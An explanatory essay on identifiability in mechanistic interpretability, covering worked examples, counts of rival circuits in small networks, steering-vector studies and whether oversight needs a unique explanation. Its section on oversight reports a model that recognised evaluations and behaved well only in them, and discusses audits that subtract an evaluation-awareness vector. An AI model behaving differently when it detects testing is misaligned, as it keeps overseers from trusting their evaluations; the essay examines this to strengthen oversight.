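# Training models to be identifiable, so that their internal mechanisms have a unique explanation

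## What it means for an explanation of a model to be unique

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds them up and usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation on that input. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, which is the network's representation of the input at that layer. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps to lower the training loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit a set of examples. For a language model that predicts the next word or word fragment of a text, the loss is high when the model gives low probability to the fragment that actually follows. Developers often add regularization, which is a penalty or constraint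 on the weights or activations, such as a penalty on large weights. Regularization favours some of the solutions that fit the data over others.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover the algorithm a model learns during training, which its developers did not write. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines it as the study of a model's activations and weights to characterise how the model computes its output. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) say that such an explanation covers what algorithm the network runs and where in the network it runs. Their example is a vision network that recognises rectangles. The "what" is that some modules detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last component checks that four right angles are present. The "where" is the set of units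 and connections that carry out these steps (a circuit), together with a rule for reading activations as "edge" or "no edge".

Several explanations can fit the same network and contradict one another. Whether a developer can train a network so that only one explanation fits is a question about identifiability, a concept from statistics.

### Identifiability and equivalence classes

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each value of a parameter θ. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) uses George Casella and Roger Berger's textbook definition, in which θ is identifiable if distinct values give distinct distributions. When two values give the same distribution, every possible dataset is equally probable under both. More data can reduce the uncertainty caused by noise, but no amount of it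 can tell the two values apart.

An equivalence class is a set of answers that cannot be distinguished using the available evidence. A quantity can be identifiable even when the full answer is not. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines an identifiable quantity as one that is constant within each equivalence class and differs between classes. Something is identifiable "up to" some change, such as reordering the units, when the members of a class differ only by that change.

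Which systems belong to the same equivalence class depends on the evidence available. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) construct two small systems, one with connections that loop back and one that is a plain chain, whose outputs follow the same probabilities for every input at a given delay. Setting the inputs and reading the outputs at that delay therefore cannot distinguish the two systems. Also recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials.

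### A network with two weights

In a network with one input x, one hidden unit, one output and no nonlinearity, the hidden unit computes w₁x and the output is y = w₂w₁x. If the training data lie on a line through zero with slope 6, the squared-error loss is (6 − w₁w₂)² times the average of x², which is zero whenever w₁w₂ = 6. The pairs (w₁, w₂) = (2, 3), (1, 6), (−2, −3) and (0.01, 600) all fit perfectly, and the equivalence class is the whole curve w₁w₂ = 6. The data therefore identify only the product of the weights, and more points from the same line would not shrink the class.

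Now add the penalty w₁² + w₂², to choose among the perfect fits. The pair (2, 3) has a penalty of 13 and the pair (1, 6) a penalty of 37. Since

w₁² + w₂² = (w₁ − w₂)² + 2w₁w₂

and the last term equals 12 all along the curve, the penalty is smallest where the two weights are equal. Only (√6, √6), roughly (2.45, 2.45), and its double sign flip (−√6, −√6) remain. An infinite class has shrunk to two members, and the sign that distinguishes them cancels in the output.

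The penalty left a single pair without adding any information about where the data came from. A different rule, such as w₁ = 1, would also have left exactly one pair, (1, 6). So uniqueness alone is no evidence that the remaining pair is right in any sense beyond being the one the training choice selects. The penalty also makes the fit slightly less accurate. In practice, a developer adds λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss, where λ is a small positive number, and this moves the minimum off the curve. If the average of x² is 1, the product w₁w₂ is 6 − λ, so λ = 0.1 gives a slope of 5.9. The pair (√6, √6) is the limit as λ goes to zero.

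The choice of data can also shrink a class. Suppose y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and the two inputs are equal in every training example. The data then identify only the sum b₁ + b₂. Adding examples in which x₁ changes while x₂ stays fixed identifies both coefficients. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about language, where testing whether sentiment varies independently of topic requires examples in which one changes and the other does not.

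### Weights, representations and explanations

Three questions about uniqueness are often conflated, though their answers can differ: whether retraining gives the same weights, whether it gives the same representations, and whether one fixed network has only one explanation.

The weights that compute a given function are almost never unique. If you reorder the hidden units of a layer and move each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it, the network computes the same function. A layer of 1,000 units has 1,000 factorial such orderings. This ambiguity matters little, because no account of the computation depends on the order of the units.

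Two networks with different weights can have the same representation up to rescaling. In the two-weight network, the input 5 produces a hidden activation of 10 under the weights (2, 3) and 5 under (1, 6), and the first activation is twice the second on every input. For large networks, the corresponding question is whether a simple map, such as a rotation or a general linear map, converts the representations from one training run into those from another. Nelson and colleagues prove that such a map nearly does so for a broad class of models that meet certain conditions.

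Even networks that match well in this way can have different mechanisms. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence step by step) to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carries the answer, meaning that copying those units' activations from a run on another input usually changes the output to the answer for that input. The smallest set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Language models that differed only in their random seed also differed in how many attention heads (the components that move information between words) carried the answer to a simple grammatical task. Linear maps do not preserve such counts, because they can spread over three units what another network holds in two.

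Whether an explanation is unique is a question about a single trained network, so retraining is irrelevant. Even when all the weights can be inspected, more than one explanation may be correct, because an explanation is a simplification and several simplifications may meet the criteria for a good one. For example, suppose two hidden units, a and b, both equal 1 when the input shows a rectangle and 0 otherwise. The network computes the total v₁a + v₂b, which training has pushed to 2 for rectangles, and outputs "yes" whenever the total exceeds 0.5. If v₁ = v₂ = 1, an analyst can delete b and reproduce every output with a alone, or delete a and do the same with b. Both of the resulting circuits are minimal, but they have no hidden unit in common.

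Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they cover the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but describe different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Explanations at different levels of detail are not incompatible in this sense. Méloux and colleagues enumerated the candidate explanations for very small networks and found many incompatible ones that met the field's own criteria perfectly.

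The rectangle example also shows that a training choice can settle one of these questions and leave another open. Among the solutions with v₁ + v₂ = 2, a penalty on squared weights selects only v₁ = v₂ = 1, which makes the weights unique but leaves both rival circuits in place. A penalty on the number of nonzero weights leaves two solutions, (2, 0) and (0, 2), and retraining may produce either. But each of those networks has only one minimal circuit, and the two differ only in the numbering of the units. The second outcome is clearly better for someone who wants to know how the network works.

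### Statistical and structural identifiability

Learning the same representation every time is different from learning the right one, and Nelson and colleagues define both. Let f and f′ be the functions from inputs to representations learned in two training runs that both reach the lowest possible expected loss. Let H be a group of simple transformations, such as all rotations, all invertible linear maps, or all reorderings of the coordinates with sign flips.

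A model is statistically identifiable up to H if, for every such pair f and f′, some h in H turns the second representation into the first, so that f = h∘f′. A weaker condition allows a small error ε and requires only that ‖f − h∘f′‖ ≤ ε, where the norm is the largest gap over all inputs, ignoring a set of inputs with probability zero.

Structural identifiability assumes that unobserved latent variables u generated the data. For pictures of a white square on a black background, u might be the square's position and size. A model structurally identifies u up to H if every f that reaches the lowest loss satisfies h∘f = u for some h in H, or ‖h∘f − u‖ ≤ ε in the approximate version. The idea comes from econometrics, where Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl asked in 1950 whether only one structure within a model could have generated the observed distribution, a question that assumes a true structure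 exists.

Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability. If h∘f = u and h′∘f′ = u, then h∘f = h′∘f′. Applying h⁻¹ to both sides gives f = h⁻¹∘h′∘f′, and h⁻¹∘h′ is in H because H is a group. In the approximate version the two errors add, so if H contains only rotations, the representations agree to within 2ε up to a rotation. For transformations that can stretch distances, the argument needs a bound on the stretching.

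Statistical identifiability does not guarantee structural identifiability, because training can produce the same wrong answer every time. Nelson and colleagues use the example of a straight line fitted to data from a curve. Suppose the truth is y = x², with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. With unlimited data, least squares always returns the line y = x − 1/6, so the coefficients are statistically identifiable even though the line does not match the curve. The two-weight network can fail similarly. Suppose a real device produced the data by doubling x and then tripling the result. Penalized training yields a hidden activation of √6·x or −√6·x on every run, never 2x. The network is therefore statistically identifiable up to a sign flip, but not structurally identifiable. If rescaling also counts as harmless, the same network does recover the device's hidden variable, so a claim of identifiability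 means little unless it specifies which transformations it allows.

The same freedom exists in much larger models. An autoencoder consists of an encoder that turns an input into a short list of latent coordinates and a decoder that reconstructs the input from them. Joshi and colleagues point out that inserting any invertible transformation after the encoder and undoing it before the decoder leaves the reconstruction loss unchanged. One solution may therefore have one coordinate that tracks speech and another that tracks music, while another solution with the same loss blends both in each coordinate. Labels on the coordinates have a stable meaning only if further assumptions or constraints rule out the blends.

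### Why an overseer might want a unique explanation

Overseers usually read a model's internals to learn what behavioural tests cannot show. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical outputs can run different computations, one using robust features and the other a brittle shortcut. A model may also have learned to recognise tests and behave differently in them. Suppose an auditor has two explanations of why a model refuses dangerous requests: a component detects harm in the request, or the same component detects signs of an evaluation. Both pass every check on the test prompts, but they predict different behaviour in deployment. If the auditor's criteria admit both, finding the reassuring one is weak evidence that the model will refuse in deployment. According to Joshi and colleagues, an identifiability result specifies which assumption to verify and which failure to expect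 if that assumption does not hold. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) write in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that models with indistinguishable accuracy can have contradictory explanations for their outputs on the same input. What an auditor learned about one model may therefore not apply to its retrained successor.

### How to measure the capability cost

A constraint on training can make a model worse at its main task. For example, the penalty above moved the fitted slope from 6 to 5.9. Researchers measure this drop in performance either as the extra loss at equal compute (the amount of arithmetic in training) or as the extra compute needed to reach equal loss.

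In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights are zero. They measured capability by the loss on the general training text, and interpretability by the average number of connections in the circuits for a set of simple tasks. Plotting these measures against each other gives a frontier that shows the best loss available at each circuit size. They estimated that the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute, for both training and use, than ordinary models of comparable capability.

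Madsen and colleagues, at the developer Guide Labs, instead compared models with and without a built-in layer of human-readable concepts at matched compute budgets. Repeating the comparison over a thousandfold range of budgets shows whether the layer reduces performance more at larger scales. They report a small, constant reduction. They also compare benchmark scores with those of other developers' models, but those models also differ in data and training recipe, so the scores are weaker evidence of the layer's effect.

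A gap in loss is hard to interpret until it is converted into compute. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) does this with a compute ratio. It fits a power law to the unconstrained model's loss over training, finds the step at which that model reached the constrained model's final loss, and divides that step by the unconstrained model's total number of steps. In an invented example, the unconstrained model ends at a loss of 2.0 and the constrained one at 2.1. If loss falls with the number of steps to the power −0.1, the compute ratio is about 0.61. If it falls more slowly, with the power −0.05, the ratio is about 0.38. The same difference in loss can therefore correspond to very different amounts of lost compute across datasets and model sizes. The estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute corresponds to a ratio of roughly 0.01 to 0.001.

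## How many explanations fit one small network

An analyst can count explanations only in a network small enough for a computer to check every candidate. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with a few units per layer on logic gates, which turn inputs of 0 or 1 into an output of 0 or 1. Their main example is exclusive or (XOR), whose output is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Several rules compute XOR, including "at least one input is 1, but not both" and "x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, or x₂ is 1 and x₁ is 0". These rules give the same output for all four input combinations but have different intermediate steps, so looking inside a network might show which rule it uses.

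### Two strategies and three criteria

Méloux and colleagues divide the field's methods into two strategies. In "where-then-what", the analyst finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what algorithm it runs. In "what-then-where", the analyst starts with a candidate algorithm and searches the network for units that carry its intermediate results.

A hand-built XOR network makes the criteria concrete. It has four hidden units:

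h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

k₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

k₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The output is y = h₁ − 2h₂ + k₁ + k₂, and any y above 0.5 counts as a 1.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | k₁ | k₂ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Where-then-what measures a circuit by its circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full network's. With h₁ alone, the answer is wrong only on (1, 1), so the circuit error is 1/4. The error is zero with h₁ and h₂, and also with k₁ and k₂. Six of the 16 subsets of hidden units have zero error, and these two pairs are the only ones where removing any unit causes mistakes. The pairs share no units and compute XOR by different rules. The first pair, h₁ and h₂, follows "at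 least one, but not both", while k₁ and k₂ each detect one of the two ways the inputs can differ.

After choosing a circuit, the analyst must interpret it. An interpretation maps each unit's activations to 0 or 1 and assigns the unit a logic gate. The interpretation is consistent if, on every input, applying each unit's gate to the values of the earlier units gives that unit's own value. In the circuit with h₁ and h₂, if any positive activation counts as 1, then h₁ is an OR gate, h₂ is an AND gate, and the output can be either "h₁ and not h₂" or "h₁ XOR h₂". Both interpretations are consistent because the two output gates differ only when h₁ is 0 and h₂ is 1, and no input produces that combination.

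What-then-where uses interchange accuracy as its criterion, which does test such combinations. The analyst runs the network on a source input, copies the activation of the unit under study into a run on a base input, and makes the same substitution in the algorithm. Interchange accuracy is the share of these substitutions after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

Suppose the network contains only h₁ and h₂, and the analyst copies h₂ from source to base for each of the 16 pairs of inputs. This intervention lets the analyst tell apart two interpretations that were indistinguishable by consistency. The algorithm ending in "h₁ and not h₂" matches the network on all 16 pairs, while the one ending in "h₁ XOR h₂" matches on 15. The XOR algorithm fails when the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 1), because the network's output is 0 − 2 = −2, which counts as 0, while the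 algorithm gives 1.

The criteria can also conflict on the same network. In the full four-unit network, h₁ and h₂ form a perfect circuit. But when the value of h₁ from a run on (0, 0) is copied into a run on (0, 1), the rule "at least one, but not both" gives 0, while the network still outputs 1 because k₂ contributes. The rule correctly describes the isolated circuit but not what h₁ does inside the whole network.

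### The count for XOR

The network that Méloux and colleagues examined most closely computes one logic gate and has two hidden layers of three units each. It has 6 + 9 + 3 = 18 connections, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to keep some connections and delete the others. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits with zero circuit error. These had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of about 45,500 circuit-interpretation pairs.

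Some of these interpretations may differ only in labelling, since which activation level an analyst calls 1 is a convention. Swapping the labels on h₁ turns OR into NOR, and a matching change to the output gate keeps the interpretation consistent. Each interpretation of a circuit with six hidden units can be labelled in 2⁶ = 64 ways. Even if the count of 535.8 treats all of these as distinct, dividing by 64 leaves more than eight interpretations per circuit on average. These must differ in more than labelling, either in where the cut between 0 and 1 falls or in what gate a unit computes.

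The other strategy did not produce a unique answer either. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms for XOR, but found 159 minimal mappings (those with no unnecessary units) of these algorithms onto the network with perfect interchange accuracy. This is more troubling than the number of circuits, because interchange accuracy requires intervening inside the network and is the stricter test.

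Depth is one source of such mappings. Suppose a second hidden layer copies h₁ and h₂ from the first. The analyst can then locate the OR and AND values each in either layer, and all four placements give perfect interchange accuracy. The four are incompatible by the definition that Méloux and colleagues use, because they put the algorithm in different places, but many readers would call them a single explanation, since the same value passes along one route. Whether the 159 mappings are 159 rival explanations therefore depends on which differences in location matter to the analyst, although mappings of different algorithms remain distinct in any case.

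Adding more tests shrinks the set of possible explanations, but not necessarily to one. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post on circuits in small networks, describes counterfactual tests, which examine what the output would have been under other circumstances. These tests narrowed the candidates further than observation or intervention alone, but did not determine which connections between the units belonged to the circuit. The post suggests that analysts may have to study the weights themselves instead of the activations.

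### Width, tasks and training data

When Méloux and colleagues also increased the width of the networks from two units per hidden layer to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by one count and from 8 to 3,700 by another. With two hidden layers, this increase in width takes the number of connections from 10 to 40, and the number of ways to delete some of them from about a thousand to about a trillion. The number of explanations grew far more slowly than the number of these candidates, but still by factors of hundreds to tens of thousands.

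Redundancy explains how a few extra units can have such an effect. If a network has h₁ and m copies of h₂, each with an outgoing weight of −2, its answer on (1, 1) is 0 as long as at least one copy remains. The network therefore has 2ᵐ − 1 perfect circuits, which is 3 for two copies and 31 for five. Training rarely produces exact copies, but any unit that can replace another has a similar effect. An idle connection, which the analyst can keep or delete without changing any answer, doubles the number of perfect circuits if the count includes those that are not minimal.

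Méloux and colleagues found fewer explanations when they trained one network on several logic gates at once, up to four. The additional tasks may use up spare units. If so, the number of explanations depends on the network's size relative to what its tasks require, and a developer who enlarged the network while adding tasks might not reduce that number.

They also looked at the loss at which training stops, at noise and at the distribution of training inputs. These settings matter because XOR specifies the right answer at only four points, and a network's behaviour elsewhere depends on how it was trained. Circuits that agree at the four points can differ at inputs between them. In the hand-built network, the input (0.4, 0.4) gives an output of 0.8 with all four units and with h₁ and h₂ alone, but 0 with k₁ and k₂ alone, so requiring agreement there would rule out the k circuit. The input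 (0.3, 0) gives 0.6 with all four units and only 0.3 with either pair, so it would rule out both. Requiring strict enough agreement eliminates every circuit smaller than the network itself, which leaves the analyst with no simple explanation instead of too many.

Networks trained on larger tasks than XOR can also have many valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 in a network trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes a method that searches language models for circuits unlike those already found. On common benchmarks for circuit discovery, it found circuits that performed the task well but shared very little structure. In one case, it found a subnetwork with only three connections, none of which was indispensable on its own.

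The language-model experiments use a looser standard for a valid circuit than the XOR experiments. A circuit qualifies if its accuracy is at most a small tolerance ε below the full model's. With ε = 0.02, a circuit that is right on 93% of prompts can explain a model that is right on 95%. The circuit may also make its mistakes on different prompts from the model, because accuracy only counts the total number of correct answers, while circuit error compares answers on each input. This looser standard may account for part of the variety of circuits in language models, but exhaustive counts on small networks show that requiring zero error does not remove that variety.

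*All Circuits Lead to Rome* measures the overlap of two circuits by dividing the number of connections they share by the number that appear in either. In the hand-built network, the h circuit and the k circuit have an overlap of 0. Two circuits that each contain h₁ and a different copy of h₂ have an overlap of 1/3. These two run the same algorithm, so a low overlap does not establish that two circuits run different algorithms. For someone trying to understand the network, a duplicate part is much less of a problem than a second algorithm.

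### Training choices and uniqueness

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop, examines which training choices make explanations closer to unique. It describes experiments that vary the architecture and training of small networks on Boolean tasks, which are built from logic gates.

The study tried two kinds of regularization, and both correlated only weakly with uniqueness. L1 regularization adds the sum of the absolute values of the weights to the loss, which pushes many weights towards zero. Orthogonalization generally means pushing the weight vectors of different units towards right angles. Larger hidden layers significantly increased the number of equivalent circuits, as Méloux and colleagues also found.

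The weak result for L1 is somewhat surprising, because simple arithmetic suggests that the penalty should remove rival circuits. In the hand-built network, as in the two-weight network, a unit's incoming weights can grow while its outgoing weight shrinks to match, so each unit can take the scale that minimizes the sum of its absolute weights. Not counting the constant −1 in h₂, the total is then about 5.7 for a network with only k₁ and k₂, about 6.8 for one with only h₁ and h₂, and about 8.8 for a blend of both pairs at half strength. All three networks give the same outputs on the four inputs. The penalty is lowest for the network with only the k circuit, which contains no rival circuit.

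Actual training can miss this solution in at least two ways. Because training adjusts weights in small steps, it can settle on a solution that no small step improves, even though a distant one has a lower penalty. It can also leave many weights small but not exactly zero, and each leftover connection that changes no answer adds to the number of equivalent circuits. A penalty may thus make a network sparser without making its explanation unique. The Boolean experiments do not show which of these problems occurred. They also do not settle what would happen under a hard limit on the number of nonzero weights, like the one Gao and colleagues use in their sparse language models.

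In the same example, orthogonalization would discourage redundant copies of h₂, since copies have parallel weight vectors. But it would also discourage a good two-unit solution, because h₁ and h₂ both have incoming weights (1, 1) and differ only in the constant.

In the workshop study, task complexity strongly predicted how many explanations fit a network, but the direction of the effect depended on the kind of explanation. Simpler tasks left the networks with a single causal pathway, meaning one route by which interventions affect the answer, but with increasingly redundant circuits along it. On a simpler task, an analyst would therefore find only one route carrying the information but more sets of connections that could count as the circuit.

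The number of circuits is the better measure for comparison with Méloux and colleagues, and on that measure the two studies agree that networks trained on less demanding tasks have more circuits that perform them. But the studies changed the tasks in different ways. One added a second logic gate, while the other replaced an easy gate with a harder one. A second gate adds an output and may share intermediate steps with the first, whereas a harder gate may only need more steps. Spare capacity would explain both results, but neither experiment isolates its effect.

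*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* examines a related question, whether networks trained on the same task reach the same internal solution. It covers 3,400 networks trained on four tasks from neuroscience, such as remembering a signal or keeping track of a position. Networks trained on the same task often performed similarly but had strikingly different internal solutions. Their dynamics differed less when the task was more complex or when feature learning was stronger, meaning that training changed the internal representations more. More complex tasks may therefore make retraining more repeatable, but even if retraining gives the same network every time, thousands of different circuits may still explain that network's behavior.

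The same caution applies to a more encouraging result with L1 regularization. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) describes networks with three hidden layers of 300 units, trained jointly on five rules for calculating with binary sequences. The networks had no separate branches for the rules. The experimenters set each weight to zero and measured how the output changed for every rule. Weights in the earlier layers tended to support many rules, while deeper layers had more weights that supported only one or a few. This pattern recurred in independently trained networks.

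After this training choice, the network had an organisation that people can describe and that returns on retraining. But removing weights one at a time is a poor test for rival circuits. In the four-unit XOR network, deleting h₁, k₁ or k₂ alone changes no answer, while deleting h₂ makes the answer wrong on (1, 1). An analyst who tried only single deletions would conclude that h₂ is the only important unit, even though k₁ and k₂ compute XOR by themselves and h₂ is needed only to cancel h₁. To show that the modules are unique explanations, the experimenters would have to search for other sets of weights that perform the same task.

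### Steering vectors in language models

Explanations of large language models often concern directions in a representation, which raises the same question of uniqueness. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a developer adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make its answers more formal. Developers usually take pairs of prompts that differ in the trait, record the activations at one layer, and subtract the average for the informal prompts from the average for the formal ones. If adding the resulting vector v makes the text more formal, that alone does not show that v is the model's representation of formality.

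Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this does not follow. Let h be the activations at the layer, and let o(h) be the model's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next word fragment. For a small enough push of strength α,

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv,

where the matrix J describes how each logit responds to a small change in each activation. If some nonzero vector n satisfies Jn = 0, then J(v + n) = Jv, and v + n steers the model exactly as v does. The vectors with Jn = 0 form the null space of J. The equivalence class of v is v plus the whole null space, which is an infinite set whenever the null space contains more than the zero vector.

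The algebra is correct, but the ambiguity exists only if J has a nonzero null space. A language model has many more logits than activations in a layer, so J's null space may contain only zero. J also depends on the prompt. Suppose a layer has three activations, and the third has no effect on the logits for one prompt, while the second has no effect for another. Each prompt alone leaves v ambiguous, but the two together determine it. v is unidentifiable across all prompts only if some direction has no effect on the logits for any of them.

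Venkatesh and Kurapath offer evidence that there are many ignored directions. They recorded activations on 200 prompts and counted the directions in which these varied appreciably. At the middle layer, they found 59 out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and 127 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller one from Alibaba. They treat the rest as having no effect. They report this remainder as 94.1% and 87.3% of the space, though their counts imply 98.6% and 93.8%. But if each prompt supplies one vector of activations, 200 prompts can reveal at most 200 directions, regardless of the model. A direction in which activations seldom vary may also strongly affect the output when a developer shifts activations along it. They acknowledge that they did not verify that their estimate matches the null space of J.

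Their main experiment tested the consequences for the models' text. For formality, politeness and humour, they extracted v from 50 pairs of prompts. They then added a random vector at right angles to v and compared text generated with the original and altered vectors on 100 new prompts, with ten samples each. A scoring rule based largely on marker words rated each text from 0 to 1. Cohen's d, the difference in mean scores divided by the spread of the scores, averaged 0.080 for Qwen and 0.100 for Llama, both below the 0.2 conventionally considered a small effect.

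These numbers are probably not strong evidence, because the altered vector is unlikely to point in a very different direction from v. A small turn would leave most behaviour unchanged even in a model with no null space. The random vector has length 1 before scaling, and the procedure scales it so that the sum is about as long as v. By Pythagoras's theorem, adding a perpendicular vector of length a to v gives a length of √(|v|² + a²). For the sum to be at most 1% longer than v, a can be at most 14% of the length of v, which turns the direction by at most about 8 degrees. Venkatesh and Kurapath do not report the length of v, so the actual angle is unknown.

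They also steered with the random vector alone. This achieved 95–100% of the score obtained with v, which they count as further evidence of equivalence. But the result fits the null-space argument badly, because a vector in the null space should change nothing when added to v and should also have no effect when used alone. A more likely explanation is that v itself hardly changed the scores. If unsteered text scored 0.60 for formality and text steered with v scored 0.61, a vector with no effect would reach 98% of the steered score.

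Another test used perturbations of the same length as v and measured the logits directly instead of using the scoring rule. The table shows how far v moved the logits from their unsteered values, and how far the perpendicular vector then moved them.

| Trait | Qwen: moved by v | Qwen: moved further | Ratio | Llama: moved by v | Llama: moved further | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 94% | 119.1 | 64.4 | 54% |
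| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 93% | 87.7 | 61.8 | 71% |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 105% | 206.0 | 121.3 | 59% |
| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 100% | 116.9 | 98.7 | 84% |
| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 85% | 120.0 | 85.0 | 71% |

These perturbations moved the logits between 54% and 105% as far as v did, whereas a perturbation in the null space would have barely moved them. So when the perturbation is large enough to matter, the two vectors have different effects on the model's output.

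Venkatesh and Kurapath draw the opposite conclusion from the same data because they use a different baseline. They divide the further distance by the distance between the logits under v and the logits when a random vector of the same length replaces v. The ratios are all below 1, from 0.47 to 0.73. But replacing v with a random vector changes the activations more than adding one to v does. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to v, so the difference between them is about √2 times as long as either. A model equally sensitive in all directions would give a ratio of 1/√2, or 0.71, and Qwen's ratios run from 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's are lower, mostly because v moves its logits further than a random vector of equal length does, which suggests that the extracted direction is special in some way.

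A weaker claim, that many different vectors raise formality equally, could still be true. Large shifts in the logits may change a text's wording without making it more or less formal, and Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that random perturbations have this diffuse effect. Their results on new topics and genres give mixed support. Most differences were small, but for truthfulness and agreeableness Cohen's d reached about 0.7 even on familiar kinds of prompts. They attribute this to noisier scoring of these traits, but noise would normally make Cohen's d smaller, because it increases the spread that the difference is divided by.

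Some ambiguity is unavoidable when the only evidence is a single score. To a first approximation, the change in the score on any one prompt depends only on how far v points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. The other 2,047 dimensions of Qwen's activations don't affect it. This is true of any model, however it was trained, because a single score cannot determine every component of v. Recording more of the output shrinks the class, as the logit measurements did.

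Training might still affect how many directions have no effect on the logits. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, another version of the same work, lists statistical independence and sparsity among the structural assumptions relevant to identifiability. But Venkatesh and Kurapath experimented on two models that were already trained, and did not test whether training with either constraint would make a steering vector unique.

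## Whether oversight needs a unique explanation

The case for training models to be identifiable rests on four premises:

1. Overseers rely on explanations of a model's internals.
2. Rival explanations that fit the evidence equally well can disagree about behaviour that nobody has seen yet.
3. Training can reduce the rivals to one.
4. The explanation that survives describes what the model does.

If all four are true, a developer can improve oversight by accepting the loss of some capability. If competing explanations never disagreed about anything that matters to an overseer, the developer would give up capability without improving oversight. It would be even worse if the only remaining explanation were false, since an auditor with several competing explanations at least knows that the question is unsettled.

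### How overseers use internals

Overseers already use model internals, sometimes without explaining them. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, describes an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose its actions to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They extracted the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

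The Google DeepMind team concludes that partial understanding can be enough. Anthropic did not need a unique account of how the model recognises tests, but it did need to exclude one rival explanation, that the vector had damaged the model in some unrelated way and the damage caused the bad behaviour. The 8% figure is evidence about behaviour outside tests if the vector only suppressed test recognition, but not if it damaged the model. Google DeepMind calls this check a core difficulty of such work. The audit therefore supports a weaker premise than the one above, that overseers need to exclude the rival explanations that would change their decision. These may be far fewer than all the possible rivals.

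Some oversight goals require telling competing explanations apart. For example, the Google DeepMind team writes in a companion post that it wants to determine rigorously why a model took a harmful action. A model that misread its instructions needs a different fix from one that pursued its own goal, so an investigator can't treat the two explanations as interchangeable.

Explanations also guide decisions about people. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reads Article 22 of the European Union's data-protection regulation as granting people an explanation of automated decisions. Auditors typically check a model's accuracy and report its SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the input features. They don't check whether the explanation would differ for another accurate model. In the paper's experiments, explanations of models with identical predictions credited different features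 in more than a third of cases. Each explanation may be right about its own model, but a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change gets advice that depends on which model the lender happened to pick. Madsen and colleagues note that the instability also affects steering and editing a model.

### Rivals that agree on every prediction

A pragmatist can accept that people use explanations but deny that they need a unique one. On this view, which goes back to philosophers such as Bas van Fraassen, an explanation is good enough if it supports prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues compare rival explanations of a network to two formulations of classical mechanics.

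A mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at a distance x from rest, can be described by either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics. Lagrangian mechanics starts from the function L = ½mẋ² − ½kx², where ẋ is the velocity. It requires that small changes to the actual path leave the total of L over time unchanged to first order, which gives mẍ = −kx. Hamiltonian mechanics treats position and momentum p as separate quantities and starts from H = p²/2m + ½kx². Its rules are ẋ = p/m and ṗ = −kx, which give the same equation when p = mẋ is substituted into the second. Lagrangian mechanics describes whole paths and Hamiltonian mechanics describes momentary states, but no experiment on the spring can favour either, a situation philosophers call contrastive underdetermination.

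The analogy is limited because the two formulations agree on every possible experiment, whereas rival circuits have usually agreed only on the experiments that somebody ran. If rival explanations of a network also agreed on every possible experiment, an auditor could use whichever was more convenient.

### Rivals that disagree on new interventions and inputs

The rectangle network from earlier, in which either unit a or unit b is enough for a "yes", shows how an intervention can rule out a circuit that outputs alone can't. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyzes the same structure formally. Outputs alone can't distinguish between the circuit with only a, the circuit with only b, and the circuit with both. But if a is forced to 1 on a picture without a rectangle, the network outputs "yes", while the circuit with only b predicts "no".

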